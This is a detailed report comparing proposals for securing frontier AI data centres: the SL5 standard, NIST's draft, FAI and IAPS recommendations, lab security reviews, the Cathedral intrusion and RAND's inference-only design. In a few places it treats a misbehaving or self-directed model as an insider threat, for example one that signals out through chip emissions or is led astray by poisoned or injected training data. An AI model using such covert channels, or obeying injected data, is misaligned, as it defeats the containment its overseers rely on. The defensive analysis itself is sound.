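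Suppose, for illustration, that preparing for SL5 costs $2 billion, that a laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of needing it, and that it would then prevent $40 billion of damage. The expected benefit to the country is $4 billion, twice the cost. If the laboratory would suffer only a quarter of the damage, its own expected benefit is $1 billion, half the cost, so it will sensibly decline to invest. The calculation assumes that the defences would work, which RAND thought plausible but did not promise.

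Company policies at the time gave Nevo some support. Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism more likely. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise calls on Washington to treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

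Nevo proposes that the White House's National Security Council and science office coordinate the sprint over two to three years. The work would cover software, hardware, staff, buildings and day-to-day security operations. On software, the NSA would help companies audit their code, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools to rewrite the insecure parts and prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. On hardware, the government would release some of its own technology for resisting tampering and limiting emissions that leak information, which it has sometimes kept from industry. It might also stockpile critical components, as it does oil. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with the methods a rival state would use, including undisclosed software flaws and physical break-ins.

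The work would proceed in stages, starting with a study of whether the government could convert existing sites. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would then fund small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes something similar. The pilot sites would let engineers test the technology and staff learn to use it, and would give the country somewhere to move a model that turned out to be critical only after training. Full-scale SL5 sites would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

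Nevo thinks such a data centre is unlikely to exist without government support. The Task Force aimed to write requirements that a private laboratory could follow, and to note where the laboratory might need government help.

### A closed network with a stricter one inside it

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their requirements as an overlay, a set of additions to NIST's standard catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what is new. The requirements start with the network.

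The whole SL5 Network, which laboratory staff use to develop, train and run models internally, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the outside world. This defends against the kind of remote break-in that Volt Typhoon and TA419 rely on, because a stolen password is of little use if nobody outside can reach the system. It also follows Thiergart's principle that every additional feature gives an attacker another way in, so a laboratory aiming for SL5 has to simplify its systems radically.

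A laboratory that adds an air gap late has to find every stray copy of its model weights and every dependency on outside systems while its work continues. Engineers constantly download software packages, use outside cloud services and let vendors log in for repairs, and all of that has to stop or move inside the isolated network. In 2025 some researchers still had model weights on their laptops, according to Thiergart.

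The air-gapped network can span more than one site. Thiergart doubts that frontier engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert, so the SL5 Network may include distant data centres and offices in places such as San Francisco, connected by encrypted links.

The Weight Enclaves inside this network are the only places where machines may work directly with the weights of the most sensitive models. They are meant to protect the weights from an attacker already in the wider network, whether a disloyal employee, malicious code or a misbehaving model. An enclave runs as little software as possible, and every program must be tested and cryptographically signed first. Nobody may write and run code there interactively, as researchers normally do. Hardware limits how much data can leave per second. Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped too, but in a looser sense, since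 requests and approved code can enter and answers can leave through a controlled boundary.

Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and no network may directly connect two of them. Anything too large for the cap has to travel between them on encrypted physical media. This seriously restricts a company that wants to spread one training run over several sites, because the machines normally exchange updates continually. As a speculative workaround, the drafters suggest that distant sites could work separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media. They admit that distributed training may be infeasible under the rule.

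A company that intends to train its largest model in one enclave must consider the single-site rule very early in planning, because it needs one place with enough land, power and cooling for the whole job. If it has already bought three medium-sized sites, better security equipment won't solve the problem. The drafters have not yet settled whether an enclave needs its own racks, room or building, which an architect would want to know before starting the design.

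### Rooms built like intelligence facilities

The physical design divides a site into red and black zones. Red zones hold every machine that stores or processes protected information, or has a network path to it. Black zones have no network path to that information, although they can be in the same building. The division keeps visitors, delivery drivers and most maintenance staff away from equipment they could copy from or tamper with. A researcher's desk must be in a red zone if its computer can reach the SL5 Network.

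Thiergart and colleagues take their guidance on building red zones from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. The rules require an unbroken enclosure, which shielding needs anyway, and forbid windows unless a safety code demands them. Every entrance has two interlocking doors with a small space between them, which stops an intruder from slipping in behind an employee. Sensors cover the entrances and detect movement inside.

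Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is in approved locked containers. A hall of running servers is presumably closer to the first case. A company that chooses a remote location for its cheap power would then need guards on site, because the nearest police station may be half an hour away.

The rules also require sound insulation, which does little to protect weights but helps protect algorithmic insights, since researchers discuss them aloud. The drafters therefore choose which parts of ICD 705 apply according to the threat. A laboratory worried only about stolen weights and encryption keys could use a smaller set of rules than one that also fears sabotage, stolen research ideas or a model acting on its own.

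At least two authorised people have to be in a red zone at all times, and anyone without the company's highest grade of vetting needs a constant escort. Applied strictly to an office in San Francisco, these rules would cover researchers at their own desks. A company would have to vet many more people to that grade than the few who look after the weights, or move most of its research out of the red zone.

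Shared power, cooling and fire suppression systems may be harder to change than walls and doors. Red zones need all three, and the same pipes and cables often serve the rest of the building. Thiergart and colleagues list the separation of these systems as an open question, along with who should inspect the result. For an intelligence facility, a government body decides whether a room meets the rules, whereas the draft gives that job to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. The drafters doubt whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance, and the officer would be under pressure to approve an expensive hall that the company is waiting to use.

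Government inspection would not settle the matter either, because foreign attackers frequently breach high-security government systems, as IAPS points out. ICD 705 is a tested starting point for keeping people and listening devices out of a room, but it was not written for a hall with tens of thousands of hot, high-power chips. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI sites to need an updated version.

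### Shielding the building and the racks

A side-channel attack could recover an encryption key from outside the room, so walls and guards do not stop it. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks. Independent researchers cannot easily check this because the chip designs are proprietary. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) found that ordinary building standards rarely recommend adequate control of emissions except for classified work.

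The draft therefore requires TEMPEST protection for every red zone. This includes radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning, which stops an attacker from working out the machines' activity from the electricity supply. The draft also bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices, so all equipment is wired.

Machines that run the most sensitive models also need a shielded rack, which has to weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. That reduces a signal's power to one ten-billionth and its electric field strength, which determines what an antenna picks up, to one hundred-thousandth. In open space, field strength falls in proportion to distance. By that simplified rule, a signal that an eavesdropper could barely detect from a kilometre away without shielding would be barely detectable about a centimetre from the shielded rack. The shielding works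 less well if somebody leaves a door ajar or a seal wears out.

The rack provides a second barrier if the room's shielding fails and separates machines within the hall. Thiergart and colleagues also favour it because an advanced model might deliberately vary its chips' emissions to send messages out. They present this as a possibility, not something anyone has observed.

A shielded rack, like a shielded room, needs a filter or seal at every opening, and it must also handle the weight and heat of the accelerators inside. An operator who adds one later may also have to replace the cooling connections. That could be expensive, and RAND's survey found that experts disagree about how serious the threat is. The drafters have not decided whether AI racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding or less.

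Some researchers are more hopeful about adding defences after a data centre is built. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers how to close hidden channels in an existing data centre. MIRI is interested in inspectors checking that a country is keeping to an AI treaty, who face a different opponent from a laboratory guarding its own building, but the physical problem overlaps. Thiergart and colleagues claim only that nobody can retrofit SL5 protections at short notice, which does not rule out slower and more expensive conversions.

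### The links between sites

Once the network includes more than one site, some of its traffic has to cross ground the laboratory does not control, where a state can tap the cables. The draft therefore requires traffic to be encrypted at the boundary of each facility by at least two devices in sequence, from different manufacturers. The idea comes from the NSA's Rule of Two. An attacker who finds a flaw in the first device, or who has persuaded its maker to weaken it, still has to get through the second. If each product had a 1 in 20 chance of containing a flaw the attacker could use, and the flaws were independent, the chance of both having one would be 1 in 400. Two devices would offer much less protection if their manufacturers bought the same chip or used the same software library.

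Each encryptor needs a partner at the far end, so a link has at least four of them. They fail closed, so a broken device blocks traffic instead of letting it through unencrypted. If each were down for nine hours a year, at different times, the link would be down for about 36 hours. The drafters have not yet worked out how to add spares without weakening the protection.

Encryptors are probably the easiest item in the draft to buy late, since they are boxes that sit at the edge of a site. Research systems that depend on the encrypted link take longer. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even several good encryptors in series can protect a long-distance connection against the strongest states. Government contractors can use NSA-certified devices, but the drafters don't know whether commercial-grade ones are enough. If they are not, even more traffic between distant enclaves would have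 to travel on physical media.

The last item is protected cabling, which runs through hardened conduit with alarms that go off if someone digs it up or cuts into it. Intelligence facilities need this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for everything that leaves a Weight Enclave and then the red zone, even when encrypted. Without this protection, an attacker who reached the fibre could record the traffic to try to decrypt it later, study its timing, or cut the fibre. On a campus, builders can lay the conduit while the trenches are open, whereas adding it later means digging again between occupied buildings.

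Taken literally, the rule would cover an answer sent hundreds of miles from an enclave to an office in another state, but nobody is likely to lay alarmed conduit the whole way. Elsewhere in the draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe protected cabling as a measure for nearby connections. That is more realistic, but it leaves the long links dependent on the encryptors.

### One experiment from start to finish

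Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wants to know whether a newly published set of programming problems would improve their lab's best model. On an ordinary network, they might start by downloading the problems and writing a few lines of code.

Under the draft, the collection first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software checks it for poisoned examples, which could teach the model a hidden behaviour, and for text that might trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Anything suspicious goes to a human reviewer. The laboratory records which version of the software checked the data, so that it can recheck the data when the software improves.

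The drafters admit that this is a weak point in the whole design. They describe detecting such content as an unsolved research problem and the best available tools as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A hostile state could get its material through the air gap by publishing a useful dataset, without breaking into anything.

If data passes, it moves into the SL5 Network. The researcher, at a wired terminal in a red zone, asks the laboratory's best model to design a test. The request goes through two encryptors as it leaves the office and the two paired with them at the data centre, then enters the Weight Enclave. The model runs there and writes the code for an experiment, and the code leaves through the capped boundary.

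The experiment runs outside the enclave, in the wider SL5 Network, on a confined machine with few privileges. It might train a small, less sensitive model on the new problems. Researchers and models can therefore try out code that has not had full human review. Requiring that review would badly slow automated research. If poisoned data has led the model to write malicious code, it starts in a confined environment, well away from the weights.

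If the small model improves, the researcher may want to train the best model on the same data. The training code must first be tested, reviewed and signed before it can enter the enclave, and the laboratory may require two people to approve the run. The weights change inside the enclave and stay there. Test scores are small enough to leave easily, and they go back to San Francisco over the encrypted link.

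The draft does not cover selling the improved model. The SL5 Network has no public-facing machines, so a company that wants customers to use the model has to put a copy somewhere less protected, where a thief could try to steal it instead. Thiergart and colleagues expect internal research to become the main source of a model's value, in which case the most valuable models might stay inside the network for some time. But a company that depends on selling access will not want to hold back its best model for long. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open research question whether a laboratory could serve models at all under SL5.

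### Progress since the first draft

The Task Force does not appear to have published a later version of the standard, but it is working on one. Thiergart spoke on SL5 at NIST's July 2026 workshop. Luis Cosio, another drafter of the standard, presented AI705 there, which adapts ICD 705 to the work areas and emissions of AI data centres. The workshop let the Task Force present its work to the agency that is developing official standards, but NIST has not adopted the Task Force's requirements.

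The group is also prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with unnamed frontier laboratories, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment notice from MATS, an AI safety training programme. Part of the work is to measure how productive researchers are behind an air gap. The result could determine whether laboratories adopt the design, because one that expects SL5 to halve its pace will keep putting off the switch. According to the notice, the technology will be needed in only one to two years.

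No frontier laboratory appears to have publicly committed to SL5. Anthropic (2026) comes closest. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it set target dates in September 2026 for "moonshot" security research projects, explaining that it might one day face the world's best-resourced attackers, but it did not commit to constructing a facility. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's safety policy names RAND's SL4, one level lower, in its industry-wide recommendations.

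Present security is lower still. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of the two leading American laboratories. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main finding, from two people familiar with the matter, that both companies are at or just below SL3. That is close to Thiergart's May 2025 guess and at least two levels short of a target that is now one to three years away.

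## The case for strengthening ordinary facilities step by step

Companies at or below SL3 have many cheaper improvements to make before they need shielded racks. NIST, FAI and IAPS all favour starting with the security standards that data centres already follow. All three would adapt these standards to AI, fix known weaknesses first, and raise the requirements as better defences become available.

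Many of the AI data centres that will matter in the next few years already exist or are under construction. According to IAPS, American operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in such sites. It expects energy shortages and slow permits to push many of them outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable. Operators will not tear these buildings down if a better design appears in 2028, but they could adopt stricter access rules and better monitoring at all of them much sooner.

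Ordinary facilities also serve customers. The SL5 Network has no public-facing machines, so its design offers little to a hospital or bank whose data is stored on a commercial cluster today.

Recent intruders have often used well-known routes. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model on limited release, through an outside contractor's access. The newsletter attacksurfaceai considers this perhaps the most significant of several recent lapses at the company (*Closing the AI Security Gap*). On 27 August more than 100 technology and finance organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter about AI-enabled hacking, urging organisations to fix existing weaknesses in their own software (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*,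 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, argues that every business that uses software should harden its defences, ideally within a few months.

The argument depends heavily on the value of each site. In a hypothetical country with 100 AI data centres, each with a 10 per cent chance of a serious breach per year, a programme that halves the risk everywhere would prevent an average of five breaches a year. Making a single site perfectly secure would prevent an average of one every ten years. At equal cost, securing the single site is the better investment only if a breach there would do more than 99 times as much damage as a breach elsewhere, since the programme would also halve the risk at that site. This is implausible for a site that serves ordinary business customers, but quite possible for the one that holds a country's most capable model.

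### What NIST took from supercomputers

NIST had already written security guidance for scientific supercomputers. SP 800-223 (2024) describes their architecture and the threats to them, and the later SP 800-234 adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to them. Guo and Tomlinson look for the differences between an AI data centre and such a supercomputer. This saves work, because a control that suits both can stay as it is.

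Supercomputers and AI data centres also differ in their software. Supercomputer operators commonly schedule jobs with a program called Slurm, whereas AI operators increasingly use Kubernetes, which runs programs in packages called containers that share one machine's operating system. AI data centres also use many kinds of accelerator, including chips Google and Amazon designed for themselves. Each kind needs its own drivers and programming tools, so there is more code for an attacker to study and for the operator to keep up to date.

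Data also moves in and out more often than in a physicist's simulation, which mostly works on files that its user loaded in advance. An AI model may fetch a customer's documents from an outside database while answering a question, and some models keep learning from live data.

### The threats in the draft

Operators often rent the same hardware to several customers, known as tenants, and may divide a single accelerator between them. If the operator does not properly clear the chip's memory after one tenant's job, the next tenant may be able to read the leftover data. A malicious tenant might also escape from its container into the underlying machine, or strain the shared power and cooling.

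Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" with three parties. The customer wants its data to stay private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard the facility against harmful code from either of them. These aims can conflict. For example, hardware that hides a customer's work from the operator also hides any attack the customer is running.

Insiders are dangerous because they already have access and can send large files out quickly over a fast network. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders too, since an agent working on its own inside the facility needs permissions much as an employee does. They also rank firmware attacks among the most significant threats, since an implant in firmware can survive completely reinstalling the operating system.

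Some companies link distant data centres to train one model, because no single site has enough power or cooling. Microsoft, for example, connects several of its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables. An attacker who reaches such a link could intercept or alter the traffic. The SL5 Standard would forbid direct connections between the enclaves that hold the model's weights, but Guo and Tomlinson accept multi-site training as normal practice. They offer no specific remedy for the danger, and none of the six groups of solutions in their draft is about these links.

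Denial of service means overwhelming a system so that legitimate users cannot reach it. An attacker can do this to an AI model with relatively few requests by writing questions that take an unusual amount of computation. If an ordinary question takes one second of an accelerator's time and a crafted one takes 100, then 1,000 crafted questions use as much accelerator time as 100,000 ordinary ones. Limiting the number of requests would not prevent this, so the gateway has to measure how much computing each customer uses. An attacker could also delay the live data that a model is learning from.

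### The proposed solutions

Guo and Tomlinson would put much of the effort into the AI gateway. They want operators to log customers' questions and the model's answers, use AI to check questions for signs of attack before they reach the model, and give the gateway enough capacity for heavy traffic. Inside the facility, operators would monitor who uses which data and models, and how programs communicate with one another. The logs would themselves be a target for theft, because a complete record of customers' questions is valuable.

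They also recommend zero trust, which means checking every user, device and program at each step because an intruder may already be inside. An administrator logged in to restart servers would still need separate permission to open a checkpoint. For the machines, they recommend confidential computing and a hardware root of trust, which is a tamper-resistant component that verifies software before it runs. Customers could then rely less on the operator's honesty, but they would depend more on the chip maker to have built these protections well.

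Guo and Tomlinson would require a person to approve critical steps, such as releasing a new model to customers, mainly to prevent mistakes. A saboteur would also have to deceive that additional person. They also want training jobs to recover from faults without starting again. With dynamic replay, for example, the surviving servers recompute only the work that a failed server lost.

Most of this is sound advice for any large computing service, and a competent operator probably does some of it already. The draft has few details an engineer could build to. For instance, it mentions that some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves, but gives no figure. The SL5 draft, by contrast, specifies how many decibels a rack must block and how many encryptors a link needs.

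The difference is partly one of purpose, because Guo and Tomlinson offer a threat analysis and basic recommendations on which NIST can later build guidelines. They cover only the computing environment, and private companies may use the publication voluntarily. The comment period closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a revised or final version since.

NIST has two related projects under way. One adapts its Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes for organisations to achieve. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers how to secure the parts of an AI system, how to use AI for defence, and how to resist attackers who use it. NIST published the draft in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. The other project, Control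 Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), adapts SP 800-53, NIST's detailed catalogue of controls. Both projects are about AI systems in general, so a company could follow them and still have no guidance on protecting a hall full of accelerators.

### Where existing standards do not fit

In February 2026 FAI published its survey of how well widely used standards suit a data centre that trains frontier models. It covered NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, AI Risk Management Framework, SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, the last of which sets requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' systems. It also covered the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the auditing scheme SOC 2, and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

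FAI considered only sites with one owner and one user, so its analysis leaves out the problems of sharing that take up much of NIST's draft. Its main conclusion was that these standards work well in the environments they were written for, and many of their controls remain essential, but they were not designed for AI training.

Conventional security concentrates on traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Operators also divide the internal network into segments and inspect the traffic between them. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators, at speeds that ordinary inspection equipment cannot handle. If 100,000 accelerators each exchanged 400 gigabits per second, an operator would need 40,000 firewalls that could each inspect one terabit per second, and the delay they added would slow the training. FAI found that these accelerator networks have nowhere to inspect traffic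 or enforce rules.

The management network is a second weak spot, because whoever controls it can spread an attack across the whole cluster. Existing standards also give too little attention to checkpoints. If a company guards its finished weights closely but keeps its checkpoints on general storage, those copies remain poorly protected.

Buyers usually press their suppliers for better security by threatening to buy elsewhere. This works poorly when only a few companies make the accelerators and network equipment, and all of them have more orders than they can fill.

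Responding to a suspected break-in is also unusually expensive. In an ordinary office, the security team can disconnect a suspicious machine while it investigates. If a cluster has 100,000 accelerators that each cost $2 an hour, a two-day shutdown costs $9.6 million. If only one alarm in twenty is real, the company spends $192 million on shutdowns, about what Google's Gemini Ultra cost to train, for each real intrusion it stops. These prices are illustrative, but costs on this scale would make managers hesitate to stop a run. The decision is much easier if the cluster can isolate a few racks while the rest keep working.

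FAI also found no common vocabulary for incidents such as checkpoint tampering or a poisoned training run, so two laboratories might record the same kind of attack under different names and never notice the pattern.

### Measures that could start now

FAI would start with the strictest standard set of controls in NIST's catalogue, the one for high-impact systems. Operators would document where a control cannot work in an accelerator network and what they have done instead. They would treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and give the management network the strongest protection in the facility, including hardened access to the small processors that control each server. They would also write plans for responding to stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints and altered training data. Operators could adopt most of these measures at an existing site without altering the building.

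IAPS wants a standard specifically for AI data centres, written in phases. The first phase would cover the best current practice, and later phases would raise the requirements to levels that could stop sophisticated state attackers. Governments could make the standard a condition of contracts and chip exports, and companies could use it to prove their security to customers, investors and insurers. This partly answers Nevo's objection that companies will not pay for protection that mostly benefits others, because the owner of a certified site could pay lower insurance premiums or win government contracts.

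IAPS also wants AI companies and governments to share information about break-ins and near misses. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of the company's technology. OpenAI concluded that the hacker was acting alone, with no connection to a foreign government, and did not notify the authorities. Its conclusion may have been right, but if it had shared what it knew, an intelligence agency might have recognised the hacker's methods or servers, and other laboratories could have checked their own systems for the same intruder.

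The remaining proposals would take years. IAPS asks governments to fund research into chips that leak less through side channels and into ways of stopping the theft of weights. It also asks them to find out which data centre components come from China and to move production to more trusted countries. The gradual approach therefore also depends on starting this work early.

### What laboratories have promised and where they stand

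Laboratories' own commitments are a poor standard for judging their security, because some are very modest. A company could keep a promise like Google DeepMind's earlier plan for SL2 and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic has been more explicit about the gap. In an August 2026 risk report, it conceded that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Faisal contrasts this admission with the company's public objections to outside criticism. Anthropic considers sophisticated insiders, and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry, but the assessments that became public in December place the company at least one level below that.

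Other outlets have repeated the *Financial Times* report of those assessments with small changes. The summary of Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) places OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3, but the article itself places them "at or below" it. Faisal and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) both use "at or just below", which is probably closest to the original. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, was firmer, telling the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

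Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had described the reviews, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. No reply from OpenAI appears to have been published. Neither company immediately answered Reuters, which could not independently verify the report.

Anthropic's objection matters because an outside reviewer cannot test whether staff follow the access rules or whether anyone would respond to an alarm. Such a review could therefore miss good defences or hidden failures. But the review's result agrees with attacksurfaceai's, which puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, and with Anthropic's own admission that it does not defend against the most capable states. The lack of protection against such states is much more certain than the exact security level.

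Rosen thinks that better security would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees reach sensitive information, all of which could slow the development of models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories "could do a lot more" and should have to. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies have begun to hire from US intelligence agencies. The new staff may know how foreign intelligence services work, but they will still need permission to impose measures that slow researchers down.

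### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, got into some of Anthropic's business systems while taking part in a programme in which Anthropic invites outside researchers to look for flaws. Four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government cost-cutting body, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The *Washington Post* published the story on 26 October after seeing a draft of Cathedral's findings.

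Cathedral's AI agents gained access to Anthropic's systems within 12 hours, through other companies' software that Anthropic used for tasks such as administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

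The 12 hours do not include the several days that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software (reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026). Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It disabled the affected products until their suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws.

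*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that the intruders did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or the model weights. That is consistent with a working barrier between the business systems and the models, but does not prove one exists, because Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, as good research practice requires. A foreign intelligence service would have used the stolen messages to find out which employees administer the clusters, and then targeted them. The Slack discussions may also have held algorithmic insights, which a thief can use without the weights.

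Each side has an interest in its version. Cathedral sells AI security tools, has contracts with three federal agencies, and benefits if a famous laboratory looks easy to break into. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the *Post*'s request. He judged that Cathedral had found a significant problem, that every company has difficulty with connections to outside software, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

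The case is good evidence for fixing ordinary weaknesses first. Anthropic's own software held up for days, but attackers broke into products that thousands of companies use within hours. Stricter checks on suppliers and tighter limits on what each outside product may read could have protected the salary records and Slack messages, which an air gap around the weights would not have done.

### Whether compliance can stop a state

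A company can pass every audit and still have its model stolen by a foreign government. Guo and Tomlinson point out that auditors have traditionally checked a system at one moment, while AI systems change constantly. A standard based on common practice will also tend not to cover the eight kinds of attack that RAND thought feasible only for leading states. Even government systems with far stricter rules suffer frequent foreign breaches.

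The documents also leave some threats uncovered. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The employee has pleaded not guilty. Guo and Tomlinson's draft leaves buildings and staff to other work, so following it exactly would not protect a company against a hidden microphone.

Supporters of gradual improvement can reply that basic security makes every attack take more time and resources. Suppose a state has one skilled team that can break into a typical AI data centre in a month. If better security raises this to six months, the team can attack two sites a year instead of twelve. The attackers may also have to use undisclosed software flaws that they would rather save, since each use risks revealing the flaw.

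This argument is convincing for most sites but much weaker for the few that a state wants most. A government prepared to spend years and $1 billion on one laboratory will accept a five-month delay. AI agents may also shorten the delay, so basic measures could help less unless defenders automate as well.

The more ambitious designs also need the ordinary measures. The SL5 draft adds its requirements to NIST's catalogue, and a shielded room gives little protection if a contractor's forgotten account still works. A laboratory that fixes its accounts, checkpoints and suppliers this year will not have wasted that effort if it later builds something stronger.

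The greater danger is that the strengthening stops at an early step, because once insurers and customers accept a certificate, a company has less reason to pay for protection beyond it. IAPS tries to avoid this by planning the later, stricter phases of its standard from the start. NIST's draft has no phases or levels, so a site manager who followed every recommendation would still not know which grade of attacker the site could stop.

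## The case for a few small facilities built only to run finished models

Running a finished model is much simpler than training one, so a building that does nothing else should be easier to defend. In August 2026 RAND published a design based on this idea, which it calls a secure inference data centre (inference means running a trained model to get answers). The design aims for SL5, the level RAND had considered impossible in 2024. It would protect the weights, the algorithms, and the users' questions and answers against the most capable states. RAND claims engineers could build such a site today with proven technologies.

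### Why a finished model is easier to protect

Researchers training a model keep writing new code, bringing in datasets, saving checkpoints and spreading the work over as many accelerators as they can get. Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so the operator can install one version of the software that runs the model, remove everything else and refuse further changes.

Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one. For example, if the weights fill two terabytes and each accelerator holds 200 gigabytes, ten accelerators can hold the model, and 20 would leave room for users' questions. A building with 400 accelerators could then run 20 copies, whereas the leading training clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips. A smaller site needs fewer staff and has less equipment to check. Questions and answers are also tiny compared with the weights, so an outgoing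 connection with very low bandwidth is enough for ordinary work.

In one respect, a model's weights are more exposed during inference than during training. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for scrambling the layout of weights in memory, points out that common software keeps a running model's weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order. During training, the weights keep changing, usually on hardware that the developer controls tightly. An attacker could, for example, run a program as another customer on the same machine or attach a device that taps the wires between chips. A site with no outside customers prevents the first attack, but a wiretap would work just as well there.

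### Partitions and one-way links

RAND divides the system into strictly separate partitions. A machine without the weights can receive questions from outside, so the machines that hold the weights do not need an outside connection. An intruder who takes over one partition still has to find a way into the next.

Data diodes connect the partitions. These devices physically limit data to one direction. A common type uses an optical fibre with a laser at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no laser, so an attacker who controls all its software still cannot send anything back through the fibre. Some products instead enforce the direction with software settings, which are weaker protection because an intruder might change them.

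The drawback of a diode is that the receiver can't confirm that a message arrived. On the internet, the receiving computer usually confirms each piece of data, and the sender resends whatever went missing. Over a diode, the sender has to send everything more than once or add extra data that lets the receiver repair errors. If each transmission had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, sending a message three times would cut the chance of losing it to 1 in a billion.

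A site with only an inward diode could not send the model's answers to users, so it needs a second diode leading out. The outward diode prevents anyone from sending commands in through it, but it does not filter what leaves. An attacker who controlled the machines holding the weights could therefore use it to send out stolen data.

A guard is a device that checks each message against fixed rules and blocks any that don't fit. Governments already use guards to move files between networks with different levels of secrecy. The systems that do this generally combine an isolated computer, a data diode and a guard, according to the patent text *Cross-Domain Solution Architecture*. At an AI site, a guard might pass only plain text of limited length. For whatever crosses between partitions, RAND adds formally verified protocols, which are rules for which messages the machines may exchange and in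 what order.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a system has a stated property in every situation the mathematics describes. Testing covers only the situations somebody tries.

A guard might be allowed to release at most 60,000 bytes of answers a day. It keeps a running total, which starts at zero. When an answer arrives, the guard checks whether adding its length to the total would exceed 60,000 bytes. If it would, the guard blocks the answer and leaves the total unchanged. Otherwise it releases the answer and adds its length to the total.

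The total starts within the limit, and each new answer keeps it there, because the guard either leaves the total unchanged or stores a sum that has passed the check. So the total can never exceed 60,000, however many answers arrive and whatever lengths an attacker chooses, which testing even a million sequences could not establish.

The proof assumes that the guard adds correctly. But an engineer might store the total in 16 bits, which can hold numbers only up to 65,535 before starting again from zero. If the guard has released 50,000 bytes and an answer of 20,000 arrives, the true sum is 70,000 but the circuit computes 4,464. That total passes the check, so the guard releases an answer it should have blocked. A proof about ordinary whole numbers would miss this error, which is a good reason to extend the proof to the actual circuit, where the error would make it fail.

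Physical faults can make a circuit fail even when its design has been proved correct. If radiation or an attacker flips the highest bit of the stored total, 50,000 becomes 17,232, and the guard will release up to 42,768 more bytes instead of 10,000. Designers can store three copies of the total and use the majority value, but only if they have anticipated this fault.

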